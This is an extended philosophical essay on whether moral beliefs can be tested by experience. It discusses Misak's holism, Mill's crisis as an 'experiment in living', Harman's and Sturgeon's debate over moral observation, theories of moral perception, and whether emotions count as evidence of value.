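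Discovering that the fetus had already died would change only how the principle applied, not the principle itself. *How Experience Confronts Ethics* (*Bioethics*, 2009) argues that analytic moral philosophy usually restricts facts to this role and wrongly prevents them from challenging norms. White's account lets experience challenge a norm, because the mother's feeling can count against the principle itself. But the account gives her little guidance about whether to revise the principle or something else. She can consider other cases, such as killing in self-defence or ending a pregnancy at eight months, and see which revision fits her reactions to all of them. This gives her some evidence, but that evidence comes from further moral reactions, whereas Le Verrier's proposal was tested in a way that did not depend on his own judgement.

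Sinclair objects that White has not shown that feelings can test moral beliefs as sensation tests scientific ones. White himself describes moral principles as a bridge between what people sense and what they feel. If so, those feelings depend heavily on background beliefs, and a report of a feeling is too far from observation to be the kind of checkpoint Quine wanted. Sinclair still allows feelings to support moral judgements indirectly, through their coherence with other beliefs and with sensory experience.

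This seems right, but the feeling's value as evidence depends heavily on which background beliefs produce it. If the mother has a clear conscience only because she already believes that a fetus is not a human being, her feeling gives her no further reason to believe it. The feeling is better evidence if she had always accepted the three premises and expected to feel guilty, but did not.

### Misak's radical holism

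In *Truth, Politics, Morality*, Misak agrees with White that moral beliefs belong in the web of belief and must answer to experience, but she counts more as experience than he does. White keeps sensation as evidence and adds feelings of obligation. Misak's view, which she calls radical holism, counts anything that forces itself on our judgement, so her evidence also includes arguments, imagined cases and what others report.

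The difference would matter to the mother in White's example. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in a famous 1971 article, asks readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless he uses their kidneys for nine months. Suppose the mother reads this and cannot believe that it would be wrong to disconnect him. On Misak's view, that is a recalcitrant experience for her principle about taking life, whatever she feels about her own abortion. A friend's account of regretting an abortion might instead support the principle. Misak allows more kinds of experience to test moral beliefs than White does, but this also creates more ways for those experiences to conflict with one another.

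Sinclair's objection to White does less damage to Misak's view. Misak thinks that all perceptual judgements involve background belief, so she never claims that a felt response is free of it. She also doesn't need moral evidence to reach us in the same way as evidence about rabbits.

Holists who hope to find indefeasible beliefs face another difficulty. If people can always give up an auxiliary assumption, they can save any belief from any experience. A defender of hanging could say that every horrified witness has weak nerves, and the tenacious man could use holism to justify keeping his beliefs. But each such defence introduces a new claim that has to fit with everything else. Some of the horrified witnesses may be surgeons or soldiers who are calm at other deaths. The defender then needs another explanation for their horror, much as believers in the planet Vulcan needed to explain why nobody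 had seen it. An indefeasible belief would be one that we would still have good reason to keep after comparing all the ways of revising our other beliefs.

Misak concedes that the parallel with science is imperfect. For one thing, we have no sense organ for right and wrong, so it is harder to explain how a moral experience could inform us about anything. But mathematicians have no sense organ for numbers either, and they still find that a proof forces them to change their minds.

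She also concedes that people agree less in ethics. White tries to reduce this difference by relaxing Quine's standard. If an observation sentence needs the assent of only most speakers, then "That's outrageous" qualifies in clear cases. White notes that Quine allows the relevant community to be a small group of scientists. Scientists may say "That's green" because their instruments detect a certain wavelength, which is information most people lack. But this reply makes agreement too easy to get. Members of a caste-bound village also agree about who is unclean. An outsider can learn to use the scientists' instruments and catch them in a mistake, but it is not obvious how an outsider could check the villagers' judgments in a similar way.

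### Do moral beliefs lead us to expect anything?

Misak also concedes that ethics has aims other than prediction. This invites the objection that a moral belief cannot clash with experience, because it never implies anything of the form "if I do A, B will follow". Quine has a similar requirement. He wants the evidence for a belief to come from a conditional that joins two observation sentences, one describing an experimental situation and the other a prediction. Peirce's account of what it means to call a diamond hard has the same form. But the belief that a hanging is unjust does not seem to lead us to expect the rope or the trapdoor to behave differently.

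Some moral beliefs produce expectations. A woman who believes that her brother is honest will expect the till to balance after his shift, and if it comes up short week after week, she should start to doubt his honesty. But a belief about someone's character is partly a belief about what he will do, and her observations do not help to establish whether stealing is wrong.

A defender of Misak could say that the expected result is a moral reaction. Opponents of hanging, for example, expect anyone who attends one with an open mind to be appalled, and they may well be right. But the prison officer expects this too, because he has seen new recruits turn pale at their first execution, and he thinks they will get over it. The prediction is about how people react, so it can succeed whether or not hanging is wrong. To use it as evidence about hanging, we again need the assumption that connects the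 reaction with the wrongness of the act. Whether the wrongness helps to explain the reaction is a separate question.

### Mill's experiment

Elizabeth Anderson offers a better answer to the objection. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), she argues that people test conceptions of the good by living by them. Her chief example is Mill, whose work explores the consequences of "a thoroughgoing empiricist outlook", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*.

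Mill's father brought him up on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. Bentham held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and that pleasures differ in value only by their amount. Mill's education also relied on a psychological theory that praise and blame can train a child to associate pleasure with almost anything, including the general good. As a teenager, Mill decided to devote his life to reforming the world. In his *Autobiography* (1873), he recalls asking himself in the autumn of 1826, when he was 20, whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He realised he would not, and fell into a depression that lasted for months. He began to recover when a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel moved him to tears, and in 1828 he found lasting help in Wordsworth's poetry.

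One expectation of the required form is that a man trained to take pleasure in the general good will feel joy when he imagines having achieved it. Mill, who had been trained this way, imagined it and felt no joy. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, notes that Anderson treats Mill's life as "a valid test of a conception of the good" and speaks of disconfirmation.

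The Quine-Duhem thesis applies to this result as well. Perhaps Mill was ill or overworked; he says he was in "a dull state of nerves". Or perhaps the psychology was at fault, since Mill came to think that his training in analysis had worn away the associations his father had tried to create. Neither explanation requires changing Bentham's theory of the good. Bentham could even cite Mill's misery as support, because he would expect a life with so little pleasure to be bad.

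Anderson blames Mill's crisis on Bentham's theory of the good because of how Mill recovered. On her reading, he needed to recognise a hierarchy of goods in which beauty, dignity and nobility rank above pleasant sensation, and the higher pleasures come from recognising excellence. She compares evaluative concepts to the theoretical terms of a science, and thinks we can test them by whether they help people understand themselves and overcome such crises. Mill's new concepts helped him do this after Bentham's had failed to.

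A Benthamite could reply that Wordsworth simply gave Mill more pleasure. But if Anderson is right, Mill could enjoy the poems as he did only because he saw their subjects as worth caring about, and he could not have got the same benefit by treating them as a means to pleasant feelings. The Benthamite might then say that people should believe in higher goods because the belief makes them happier. This is consistent, but it concedes that Bentham's theory is a poor one to live by. That does not make the theory false, but a pragmatist would consider it a serious objection to any theory of the good.

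### Does this test a moral belief?

Mill's breakdown bears most directly on a belief about what makes a person's own life go well. It does not obviously test any belief about how to treat others, since Mill could have recovered and become a cultivated egoist. His experience was not evidence against the utilitarian principle that everyone's good matters equally, and he remained a utilitarian.

Experience could still affect a person's moral beliefs indirectly. A utilitarian thinks a government should produce as much good as it can. Bentham said that, prejudice apart, the children's game of push-pin is as valuable as music and poetry. On his view, the government has no reason to favour poetry if both give the same amount of pleasure. If Mill is right that some pleasures are better in kind, it may have such a reason. An experience that changes a utilitarian's theory of well-being can therefore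 overturn his belief about what a government ought to do, because that belief depends partly on the theory. Most moral beliefs that involve harm or benefit depend on such a theory to some extent.

Schliesser remarks that Mill's experiment is notably first-personal. Such an experiment is well suited to testing what makes Mill's own life go well, but it is a bad test of justice. A slaveholder might live by his beliefs for 50 years and be entirely content. To find evidence against them, he would have to consider what the people he enslaved could tell him and accept that their suffering counts, which is itself a moral belief.

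Unlike most moral examples, Mill's experiment showed a theory failing by its own standard. Bentham's theory was supposed to bring happiness, and Mill was unhappy. Some moral beliefs can fail in the same way. For example, a colonial official may believe that British rule in Burma is justified because it benefits the Burmese. If he sees that it makes most Burmese worse off, he has to give up the belief or find another justification. Quine is right that the official judges British rule by his own moral standard, but he doesn't decide whether British rule meets that standard, and he can be surprised to find that it doesn't.

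The standard itself is harder to test. If the official held that the British had a right to rule whether or not it helped the Burmese, evidence of their poverty would not trouble him. He might still come to feel ashamed of what he was doing, as Orwell did after five years in the imperial police. Misak counts this as recalcitrant experience, and it can give him good reason to change his mind. But to change it, he would have to trust his shame more than his principle, whereas Mill did not need to trust any moral feeling to notice that he was miserable.

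Sinclair points out that Quine thought economics, sociology and history contribute to our understanding even though they often lack observational checkpoints. These subjects are a fairer comparison for ethics than astronomy is. Historians cannot rerun a revolution, and they often disagree about which assumption to give up when a new document doesn't fit. But they can show the same document to a colleague who holds the opposite theory. Nobody else could have had Mill's breakdown, so he could at best describe it to other inquirers and let them compare it with their own lives.

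## Can we perceive that something is wrong?

Several people can watch the same act and compare what they saw, whereas only Mill experienced his breakdown. Suppose a passer-by turns a corner and sees some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. He judges at once that they are doing wrong, and almost anyone beside him would agree. The case comes from *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality* by the American philosopher Gilbert Harman (1977). Harman argued that the judgement is evidence about the passer-by and not about right and wrong, and most later writers on moral perception have had to answer his argument.

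### Harman's two observers

Harman accepts much of what Misak and White say. He agrees that people test moral principles against cases. One such principle is that we should always save five lives rather than one. A doctor in an emergency room who can save either one badly injured patient or five others should save the five, which fits the principle. But the principle also implies that a surgeon should cut up a healthy man who has come in for routine tests and give his organs to five dying patients. Harman thinks the surgeon obviously must not do this, so he rejects the principle. He also agrees that all observation depends on earlier learning. Even to see children burning a cat, the passer-by has to know what children, cats and petrol are.

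His objection concerns the reason why an observer makes a judgement. He compares the passer-by with a physicist watching a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible trails of vapour. The physicist sees a trail and thinks, without conscious reasoning, "There goes a proton". The argument goes like this:

1. An observer's judgement is evidence for what he judges only if its truth helps to explain why he made it.
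2. The best explanation of the physicist's judgement includes a proton, which caused the trail he saw.
3. The best explanation of the passer-by's judgement includes the children, the burning cat and the moral outlook he acquired as he grew up. It does not include the wrongness of burning the cat.
4. So the physicist's judgement is evidence that a proton was there, but the passer-by's judgement is not evidence that the act was wrong.

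The physicist's training also helps explain his judgement. But if his training alone would have made him think "There goes a proton", no matter what had passed through the chamber, Harman would not count his judgement as evidence either.

"Observation" can mean what the passer-by observes, that the act is wrong, or the event of his observing it, and this ambiguity makes the gap easy to miss. The principle that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong may well explain why burning the cat is wrong, but it does not seem to explain why the passer-by thought it was. Harman considers the possibility that the children burn the cat because it is wrong, in which case the wrongness might seem to explain what the passer-by sees. He answers that the children act on their belief that it is wrong, which they could have whether or not it was true.

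Misak compares ethics with mathematics, but Harman thinks observation supports mathematics better. Nobody has causal contact with the number 12, but physicists need arithmetic to explain what they observe, so their observations support arithmetic indirectly. According to Harman, we never seem to need a purely moral assumption to explain an observation.

### Sturgeon's counterfactual test

Nicholas Sturgeon, a philosopher at Cornell University, replied in "Moral Explanations" that moral facts explain a great deal. One of his examples is Midshipman Woodworth, who failed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, settlers stranded in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47. Sturgeon thinks we can explain this failure by saying that Woodworth was "no damned good". He also explains Hitler's crimes by Hitler's depravity. His most ambitious example is the movement against slavery, which arose only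 in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and mainly in Britain, France and the English- and French-speaking parts of North America. He thinks this is partly because slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

*Reply to Harman* (2022), a set of Pomona College course notes, gives the obvious response to the Woodworth example. Woodworth was vain, indecisive and indifferent to the people he was meant to help, and these traits explain his conduct without the further claim that he was bad. Sturgeon answers that having these traits is what made him bad, so the moral and psychological explanations don't compete. He thinks we discover such connections, as chemists discovered that water is H2O, rather than making them true by definition. But chemists can describe how they made their discovery, and, as *Reply to Harman* points out, Sturgeon can't easily say how anyone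 discovers what makes a character bad.

Sturgeon also offers a general test of whether one fact is relevant to explaining another. If a fact is irrelevant to an outcome, the outcome would have happened without it. In the case of the cat, the test is whether the passer-by would still have judged the act wrong if it had not been wrong. Sturgeon assumes, as most moral philosophers do, that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So to imagine that the children are not doing wrong, we have to imagine them doing something else, such as stroking the cat. The passer-by would not have judged that wrong, so the wrongness of the actual act passes the test.

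Whether an act's wrongness helps to explain someone's judgement that it is wrong depends on the observer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* gives the example of a man who hates children and thinks that any child having fun must be up to no good. He would have condemned the children even if they had been stroking the cat, so the wrongness of burning it does not help to explain his judgement. This seems to me the most useful part of Sturgeon's reply for anyone who wants to use moral experience as evidence, because it distinguishes observers whose judgements vary with what they see from those whose judgements do not.

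Harman might object that this is the wrong comparison. We should hold everything else fixed, including the flames and the cat's screams, and ask whether the passer-by would still have condemned the act if burning a cat were morally innocent. Presumably he would have. Sturgeon accepts this but says the physicist is in the same position. If physicists were completely wrong about what vapour trails indicate, this one would still have thought "There goes a proton" when he saw the trail, even with no proton there. Eighteenth-century chemists made a similar mistake when they thought they were watching phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, escape from burning wood.

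In a 1986 reply, Harman said that passing the counterfactual test is not enough. He wanted a believable account of how an act's wrongness could help to produce someone's disapproval. We could not believe, for example, that wrongness changes the light that an act reflects into the observer's eyes. Someone could also accept Sturgeon's counterfactual while holding that the cat's suffering alone explains the disapproval and that the wrongness merely accompanies the suffering. Similarly, in one ordinary sense, there would have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen, but the fall does not explain the storm.

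Sturgeon replied that this objection proves too much. Pain depends on events in the brain, and chemical properties depend on physical ones, but we still say a man shouted because he was in pain. Alexander Miller, in a 2003 introduction to metaethics, grants the comparison but thinks Harman is right on the narrower point. If a property could pass the test while explaining nothing, passing the test does not prove that a property explains anything.

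Miller suggests that Sturgeon could use an idea from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, certain molecules hit the glass and break it. But we also explain the crack by saying that the water was boiling, because this ensured that some molecules or other would hit the glass hard enough. Similarly, the passer-by reacts to this cat and these flames, but he would have reacted in much the same way if the children had been drowning a dog. We identify what these cases have in common when we say that he reacted because the act was wrong, or cruel.

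Moral explanations of this sort may be good, but they support Misak's cognitivism less than we might expect. Neil Sinclair (2012) argues in *Expressivist Explanations* that expressivists can also accept them, without treating them as second-rate. If he is right, a philosopher who thinks that "wrong" expresses an attitude can agree that the passer-by was appalled because the act was wrong.

### Explaining a belief by the reasons for it

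Harman's first premise is also doubtful. It is a claim about what counts as evidence, and it does not help explain anything we observe, so by its own standard we have no evidence for it. Harman himself says in his next chapter that the premise is too strong as a general rule. Facts about the average American never explain what we observe a particular American do, but we can have evidence about the average American because we have evidence about individuals. He therefore takes seriously the possibility that moral facts consist of more ordinary facts.

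The barometer also counts against the premise. Its fall is good evidence that a storm is coming, although the storm does not explain the fall, because low pressure explains both. Similarly, the cat's agony helps to explain why the passer-by is appalled, and it may also be what makes the act wrong. His reaction would then be evidence of wrongness without being an effect of it. But people learned to connect low pressure with storms by recording each separately, whereas we have to make a moral judgement to connect agony with wrongness. Harman says that anyone who already accepts that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong can treat what he sees the children do as observational evidence that they are doing wrong. His argument therefore leaves moral observation some value as evidence, but only for people who already hold some moral beliefs.

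Misak is right that causal theories are themselves products of inquiry, but this doesn't fully answer Harman, who agrees that the physicist sees a proton only with the help of a theory. He relies on the fact that physicists can explain how protons affect observers, while moral philosophers have no comparable account of wrongness. More helpfully, Misak adds that facts about right and wrong, if there are any, will be "mightily dependent on human practices and natures". If so, we should not expect wrongness to act on our eyes as a particle does. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin ridiculed this expectation by imagining moral particles, which he called "morons".

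But we still need to know how a moral belief could be more than a product of upbringing. David Wiggins suggests that we can explain some beliefs by showing that there is "nothing else to think". His model is arithmetic. A child believes that seven and five make twelve, and a psychologist could explain this by describing how her teacher drilled her. But we can also explain it by setting out the rules for counting and adding, and showing that they leave no alternative to twelve. Since the child understands the rules and can count, we should expect her to give this answer. We need the fact that seven and five make twelve to explain why careful people everywhere get the same result, however their teachers taught them, even though the number twelve has not caused anything.

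Wiggins thinks that some moral beliefs, such as the belief that slavery is unjust, have explanations of this form. In the case of the cat, we would point out that it is in agony, that it has harmed nobody, and that the children gain only a few minutes' amusement. Someone who understands all this will find no way to think the act acceptable. If we can explain the passer-by's belief in this way, its truth is part of the explanation, because the considerations that explain why he believes it also show it to be true.

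But the phrase "nothing else to think" is ambiguous. It might mean that the passer-by is unable to think anything else. The man whose family taught him that a low-caste touch pollutes may be equally unable to think otherwise, and Harman can explain both cases by upbringing. Or it might mean that nothing else is reasonable, but then Wiggins is relying on a standard of what is reasonable in ethics, which Harman would ask him to justify. I think Wiggins can accept this second meaning without much difficulty, because mathematicians also rely on their own standards of proof when they explain why people accept a theorem. But we can distinguish the two men only by going through the alternatives to their beliefs. For the man who feels polluted, one alternative is that the neighbour's hand is like anyone else's and his family taught him to fear it. To defend his belief he has to rule this out, and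 it is hard to see how he could.

This method of explanation suits Misak well. It can show that, as far as anyone can tell, a question has no other tenable answer, and that is the best sort of evidence she could ask for that a belief is indefeasible. But her account then depends less on the passer-by's first impression than on whether the alternatives to that impression fail.

### Seeing wrongness and inferring it quickly

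Even if wrongness helps to explain the passer-by's judgement, he may not literally see it. He might see only the flames, the cat and the children, and infer from them that the act is wrong so quickly that he doesn't notice the inference.

Robert Audi, an American philosopher who also believes that reflection alone can reveal some moral principles, argues in his 2013 book *Moral Perception* that we can perceive that an act is wrong. He thinks we do this by perceiving the features that make the act wrong, much as we see that a man is angry by seeing his face redden and his jaw tighten. The observer also senses that the act does not fit the situation, and this sense is part of his experience of the act, not a conclusion he draws from it. Audi says that moral properties are perceptible even though, unlike redness, they are not sensory.

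In *Moral Perception and the Contents of Experience* (2016), Preston Werner argues for moral perception by comparing an ordinary observer with someone who has a severe deficit in emotional empathy, drawing on psychological research into such people. The two could look at the burning cat from the same place and see the same shapes and colours, but their experiences would be very different. Werner considers several explanations of this difference. Assuming that there are moral facts and that we can know some of them, he concludes that the ordinary observer's experience represents the act as bad and the other person's does not.

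The comparison shows that something is missing from the second observer's experience. It may not be a perception of badness, because the ordinary observer also feels horror and pity, which alone could explain the difference. Werner can reply that the horror is a way of registering that the act is bad. That reply moves the question from perception to emotion, though some philosophers treat emotions as perceptions of value.

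Pekka Väyrynen thinks that we don't need moral perception to explain judgements like the passer-by's. In *Doubts about Moral Perception* (2018), he describes the passer-by as making a transition in thought from what he sees to a moral judgement. How immediate the judgement seems depends on how readily the scene triggers a response in someone with his moral beliefs, training and habits. An experienced driver who sees brake lights ahead similarly thinks "he's stopping" without noticing any reasoning. This view has the advantage of simplicity, because the same account also covers cases in which there is nothing to see. If a friend told the passer-by about the cat over the telephone, he would judge just as quickly that the children had done wrong, but nobody would say that he had perceived it.

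Psychologists can tell perception from judgement by looking for aftereffects, among other methods, although these are hard to apply to wrongness. People who stare at a waterfall and then look at the rocks beside it see the rocks drift upward, which suggests that the visual system itself registers motion. In 2013, Martin Rolfs and colleagues found a similar effect for causation. They repeatedly showed people one disc striking another and launching it. Afterwards, the viewers were less likely to see an ambiguous collision as a launch, but only in the part of the visual field where they had watched the earlier collisions. If cruelty had an aftereffect tied to one part of the visual field, that would be strong evidence that people see it. But if people only found a scene less cruel after watching many worse ones, their standards might simply have changed.

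Another test is whether an impression survives the discovery that it is false. Optical illusions usually do, which is why Peirce's own train still seemed to move after he noticed there was no jarring. Suppose the passer-by learns that he has walked on to a film set and the cat is a mechanical model. He may still feel a little shaken, but the act will probably stop seeming wrong almost at once. This somewhat supports Väyrynen's view, because a conclusion someone draws from his beliefs should change when those beliefs change.

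Even if the passer-by inferred that the act is wrong, he has had an experience in Misak's sense, because an inference so quick and habitual that he cannot control it forces itself on him as much as a perception does. Peirce thought there was no sharp line between perceptual judgements and the guesses people make when they explain things. But whether the passer-by perceived or inferred the wrongness does affect what his judgement is evidence for. If he inferred it partly from his belief that cruelty to animals is wrong, he cannot treat his judgement as fresh support for that belief.

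### When belief shapes what people see

Moral perception can run into the same difficulty if the observer's beliefs affect what he perceives. The philosopher Susanna Siegel gives the example of Jill, who believes before she meets Jack that he is angry with her. Her belief makes his neutral face look angry to her. She takes that look as evidence and becomes more confident that he is angry, although her own belief produced it. A passer-by who thinks that the local children are vicious may likewise see cruelty when the children are trying to put out a fire.

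A little probability theory helps to show when this is a problem. Let C be the claim that an act is cruel, and let S be the fact that it strikes an observer as cruel. S supports C only if the observer is more likely to have this reaction when the act is cruel than when it is not, and the strength of the support depends on the ratio

P(S given C) / P(S given not-C).

Suppose acts of a certain kind strike one observer as cruel 90 per cent of the time when they are cruel and 10 per cent of the time when they are not, a ratio of nine. If we thought an act was equally likely to be cruel or not, his reaction should raise our confidence that it was cruel from 50 to 90 per cent. The man who hates children reacts in the same way 90 per cent of the time whatever they are doing, so his ratio is one and his reaction, however strong, should not change our confidence.

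Prior belief therefore does not always spoil an observation. A radiologist's training lets her see a tumour where other people see a grey patch. It raises the ratio, whereas Jill's suspicion lowers it toward one. A hospital can check the radiologist's readings against biopsies. To calculate the ratio in ethics, we would likewise need some other way of finding out which acts are cruel. We have a partial check for cruelty, since we can find out whether the cat was suffering and whether the children knew it. For wrongness, we mostly have other people's moral judgements, which may share the same bias.

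A person can still notice that her beliefs are distorting what she sees. Iris Murdoch, the novelist and philosopher, describes a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law common, noisy and tiresomely juvenile, but behaves impeccably toward her. In time she admits to herself that she is conventional, certainly jealous and perhaps snobbish, and she decides to look again. She comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and refreshingly simple, though the younger woman has not changed.

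Murdoch realises that the mother-in-law might be deceiving herself the second time, perhaps because she wants to think well of her son's choice. But the second impression has an advantage because it has survived her search for reasons to distrust it. Jill could test her impression of Jack's face in the same way, by asking herself whether she would have thought him angry if he had been a stranger.

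### The moral pop-out experiments

In *The Moral Pop-Out Effect* (2014), the psychologists Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel claim to have found experimental evidence that moral concerns affect what people see. In three experiments, they flashed strings of letters on a screen, covered them with a mask, and asked participants whether each string was a word. Some of the words related to morality. Participants correctly identified these more often than the other words, but only when the display lasted just long enough to make the words ambiguous. There was no difference when the words appeared too briefly to see or long enough to read easily. Gantman and Van Bavel also report that the effect did not come from the moral words being more arousing, more extreme, or more positive or negative.

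Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, who study vision, suspected that the effect came from semantic priming and had nothing to do with morality or perception. Semantic priming is a well-known effect in which reading one word makes related words easier to recall. The moral words in the original experiments, such as "punishment" and "victim", were related in meaning, but the non-moral words were not. Recognising a word requires retrieving it from memory as well as seeing it, so priming could produce the result without changing what anyone saw.

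Firestone and Scholl tested this in *Enhanced Visual Awareness for Morality and Pajamas?* (2015) by using the same method with words from categories with no moral significance. Fashion words, such as "pajamas" and "stiletto", popped out too. They concluded that the moral effect was probably priming as well, since people are very unlikely to have a special sensitivity to fashion.

Gantman and Van Bavel did not accept this. In *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* (2016), they report a weaker effect in people who had first been exposed to justice being done. If relatedness of meaning were the only cause, thinking about justice should have made moral words easier to recognise. In a later study with other colleagues (2020), they recorded electrical activity in the brain during the task. The activity began to differ between words and non-words about 200 milliseconds after a string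 appeared, and between moral and non-moral words about 100 milliseconds later. They concluded that the brain may give priority to moral content after it first encodes a word but before later memory processes. This is early, but the brain could already have begun working out what the word means, so the result does not establish that morality affects vision itself.

I think Firestone and Scholl are more convincing here, since they found the same effect with words about fashion, which shows that the basic result needs no moral explanation. But the dispute matters less to moral perception than its name suggests, because the experiments measure how easily people recognise words. Someone who spots the word "victim" has not seen anyone being wronged, and could recognise such words very quickly while still being very bad at recognising victims.

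A 2018 study by Julian De Freitas and George Alvarez came closer to the passer-by's situation. They showed people a simple animation of an ambiguous car collision that ends with someone injured. By changing irrelevant details of the display, sometimes by only a fraction of a second, they created an illusion that one car had caused the other to move. This systematically changed whom people blamed, although they were unaware of the influence. The experiment shows that people rely on vision for an important part of their moral judgement, who did what to whom, and that an illusion about this can mislead them. It does not show that people see blame itself. Investigators can correct such an illusion without making any moral judgement of their own, which they could not do with a mistaken moral principle.

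### Why "cruel" may be a better candidate for truth than "should"

The passer-by could judge that the children are cruel, or that a woman standing nearer to them should intervene. In *Truth, Politics, Morality*, Misak suggests that judgements like the first may be better candidates for truth than judgements about what someone should do. Wiggins also distinguishes evaluating people and acts from deciding how to act.

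Philosophers call "cruel" a thick term because it both describes and evaluates. Roughly, an act is cruel if someone inflicts suffering and is indifferent to it or enjoys it. Much of this can be investigated, so people who disagree about whether an act was cruel often know what would settle the matter. The passer-by, for example, would withdraw the word if he learned that the cat was a model. Cruelty also does well by Harman's standard, because it helps to explain why the cat is screaming, why it will run from children in future, and why the neighbours keep their own pets indoors.

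Whether the woman should intervene depends on everything that counts for or against it. She may be alone with a small child of her own, the children have petrol, and she could telephone for help instead. Two sensible people could agree about all of this, and agree that the children are cruel, but give different answers because they weigh the risks differently. Wiggins thinks practical questions may have more than one reasonable answer. If so, there will sometimes be something else to think, and neither answer will have the support of all further inquiry.

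Väyrynen argues in his 2013 book on thick concepts that the evaluation we associate with a word like "cruel" is not part of its meaning, and that speakers usually convey it by using the word in a setting where everyone shares the evaluation. If that is right, an explanation that appeals to cruelty may appeal only to suffering and indifference, and Harman can accept it without accepting any moral facts. The way people talk about bullfighting gives Väyrynen's view some support, since an enthusiast may admit that it is cruel but deny that it is wrong.

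Even on a more generous view of thick terms such as "cruel", a true judgement that an act is cruel leaves many practical questions open. Orwell could have kept believing that the hanging in Burma was cruel even after he changed his mind about whether the state should punish.

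## When is a feeling evidence about right and wrong?

Orwell judged the hanging in Burma wrong largely because of the horror he felt while watching it. A philosopher could make three different claims about that horror. It may have caused his judgement, as tiredness may cause a magistrate to pass a harsher sentence. His judgement may have expressed it, as a non-cognitivist would say. Or it may have been evidence that the hanging was wrong, which anyone trying to judge the matter correctly should give some weight. Misak needs the third claim, and so does White when he lets a feeling of obligation count against a principle.

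None of these claims implies the others. The magistrate's tiredness affects the sentence but is not evidence about the defendant. The prison officer's pity may be good evidence about whether hanging is wrong, even though it doesn't change his beliefs. And if "hanging is wrong" merely expresses horror, the horror cannot support it, just as a groan expresses pain and is not a conclusion drawn from it. Psychologists have mostly studied whether feelings cause moral judgements. Their results bear on whether feelings are evidence only when they show what the feelings depend on.

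### Anderson's three conditions

Anderson (2004), in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, defends a more general claim than the one she makes about Mill. She argues that ordinary emotional experience can support or undermine value judgements. Her opponents think science must be free of values because no observation could count for or against a value. They also tend to complain that feminist researchers ignore facts that are inconvenient for their politics. She points out that facts could be inconvenient in this way only if they could count against values. These critics really fear dogmatism, but people need not hold their values dogmatically. Many committed communists in Eastern Europe, for example, lost their convictions when they found out what life under communism was like.

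Anderson uses "emotional experience" to mean experiences like joy at seeing someone, boredom with a hobby or awe at a giant redwood. These experiences are about something, present it in a good or bad light, and reflect what the person cares about. She thinks a mental state can be evidence for a judgement if it meets three conditions. It must represent the world as being a certain way, it must be independent of the judgement, and it must be defeasible, so that the person can discount it on learning that it misrepresents things.

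Her example is Diane, who goes into politics expecting to love it. The backbiting dispirits her, raising campaign money makes her feel compromised, and her victories in the legislature feel hollow. These feelings make her work seem not worth doing, and they are independent of her earlier beliefs and desires, because she expected the opposite. They can also be corrected. When Diane finds one victory merely symbolic, her ally Sharon tells her that it has changed the terms of the debate. If Sharon is right, Diane's disappointment comes from taking too narrow a view, and she should discount it.

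Independence is probably the most useful condition, because it excludes cases like Jill's, in which her belief that Jack was angry made his face look angry to her. It also favours surprising feelings, such as Diane's misery.

A feeling could meet all three conditions and still be unreliable. Anderson answers that we would be "crazy" not to trust an emotion that meets them, except in special cases such as depression or the effects of drugs. Otherwise, she argues, we would have to advise Diane to go on valuing a career that makes her miserable. This is convincing about Diane, but partly because her misery is one of the things that make the career bad for her. Orwell's horror was not part of what made the hanging wrong, if it was wrong, since the man would have died in the same way in front of a witness who felt nothing. So Anderson's argument works better for judgements about what is good for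 the person who has the feeling than for judgements about how to treat someone else.

### What divorced women told researchers

Anderson's main example of this kind of evidence comes from research on divorce. The clinical psychologist Judith Wallerstein had concluded that divorce scars children for life, but she studied people in a clinical setting, where families who were coping well were unlikely to appear. For their 1997 book *Separating Together*, Abigail Stewart and her colleagues found families through court records instead. They treated divorce as a possible opportunity for growth as well as a loss, and asked people how they felt about the changes in their lives.

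Seventy per cent of the women judged that their personalities had improved since the divorce. Many acknowledged that their incomes had fallen but were pleased with the change in their finances because they now controlled their own money. A researcher who recorded only incomes would have concluded that these women were worse off and missed that they preferred the new arrangement.

Stewart's team were feminists, and a critic might suspect them of finding what they hoped to find. Anderson replies that values distort research only when they fix its conclusion in advance, and that these researchers got several results they did not want. For instance, some children seemed to suffer from regular visits by their fathers. The team looked further and traced the problem to parents who were still fighting and had a chance to argue at each visit. They then decided they should examine their welcome findings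 just as hard. One of these was that divorced mothers were better adjusted if they worked full time. When the team looked again, they found that mothers who had stayed at home before the divorce did worse if they took a job.

The women's reports are still weaker evidence than the 70 per cent figure suggests. Someone who has given up a lot for a divorce has a motive to believe that it improved her, and she cannot compare herself with the person she would have become by staying married. Anderson claims only that people have a privileged but fallible authority about their own well-being, which seems right. The women's feelings are therefore evidence against the view that divorce is wrong because it ruins women's lives, but much weaker evidence against the view that marriage vows are binding whether or not keeping them makes anybody happy.

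### Emotions as perceptions of value

The philosophers Christine Tappolet and Sabine Döring think that an emotion is a perception of value, or at least very like one, which would let feelings support judgements of this other kind too. A man who fears a snarling dog experiences it as dangerous, much as he experiences a lemon as yellow, and a woman who is indignant at a verdict experiences it as unjust. Neither has inferred this or chosen to experience it. Many philosophers hold that we may believe what we seem to see unless we have reason to doubt it. If emotions are perceptions, the same rule applies to them, and Orwell was entitled to think the hanging wrong until he found a reason to distrust his horror.

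The theory is attractive partly because it explains how an emotion can persist against a person's better judgement. David Hume described a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage, who trembles although he knows that he cannot fall. If his fear were a belief that he is in danger, he would be contradicting himself. On the perceptual theory, he is more like someone looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Anderson makes the same comparison. Critics such as Bennett Helm think it understates the man's irrationality. Nobody is irrational for seeing the lines as unequal, but something about his trembling does seem irrational, and he might sensibly try to get over it.

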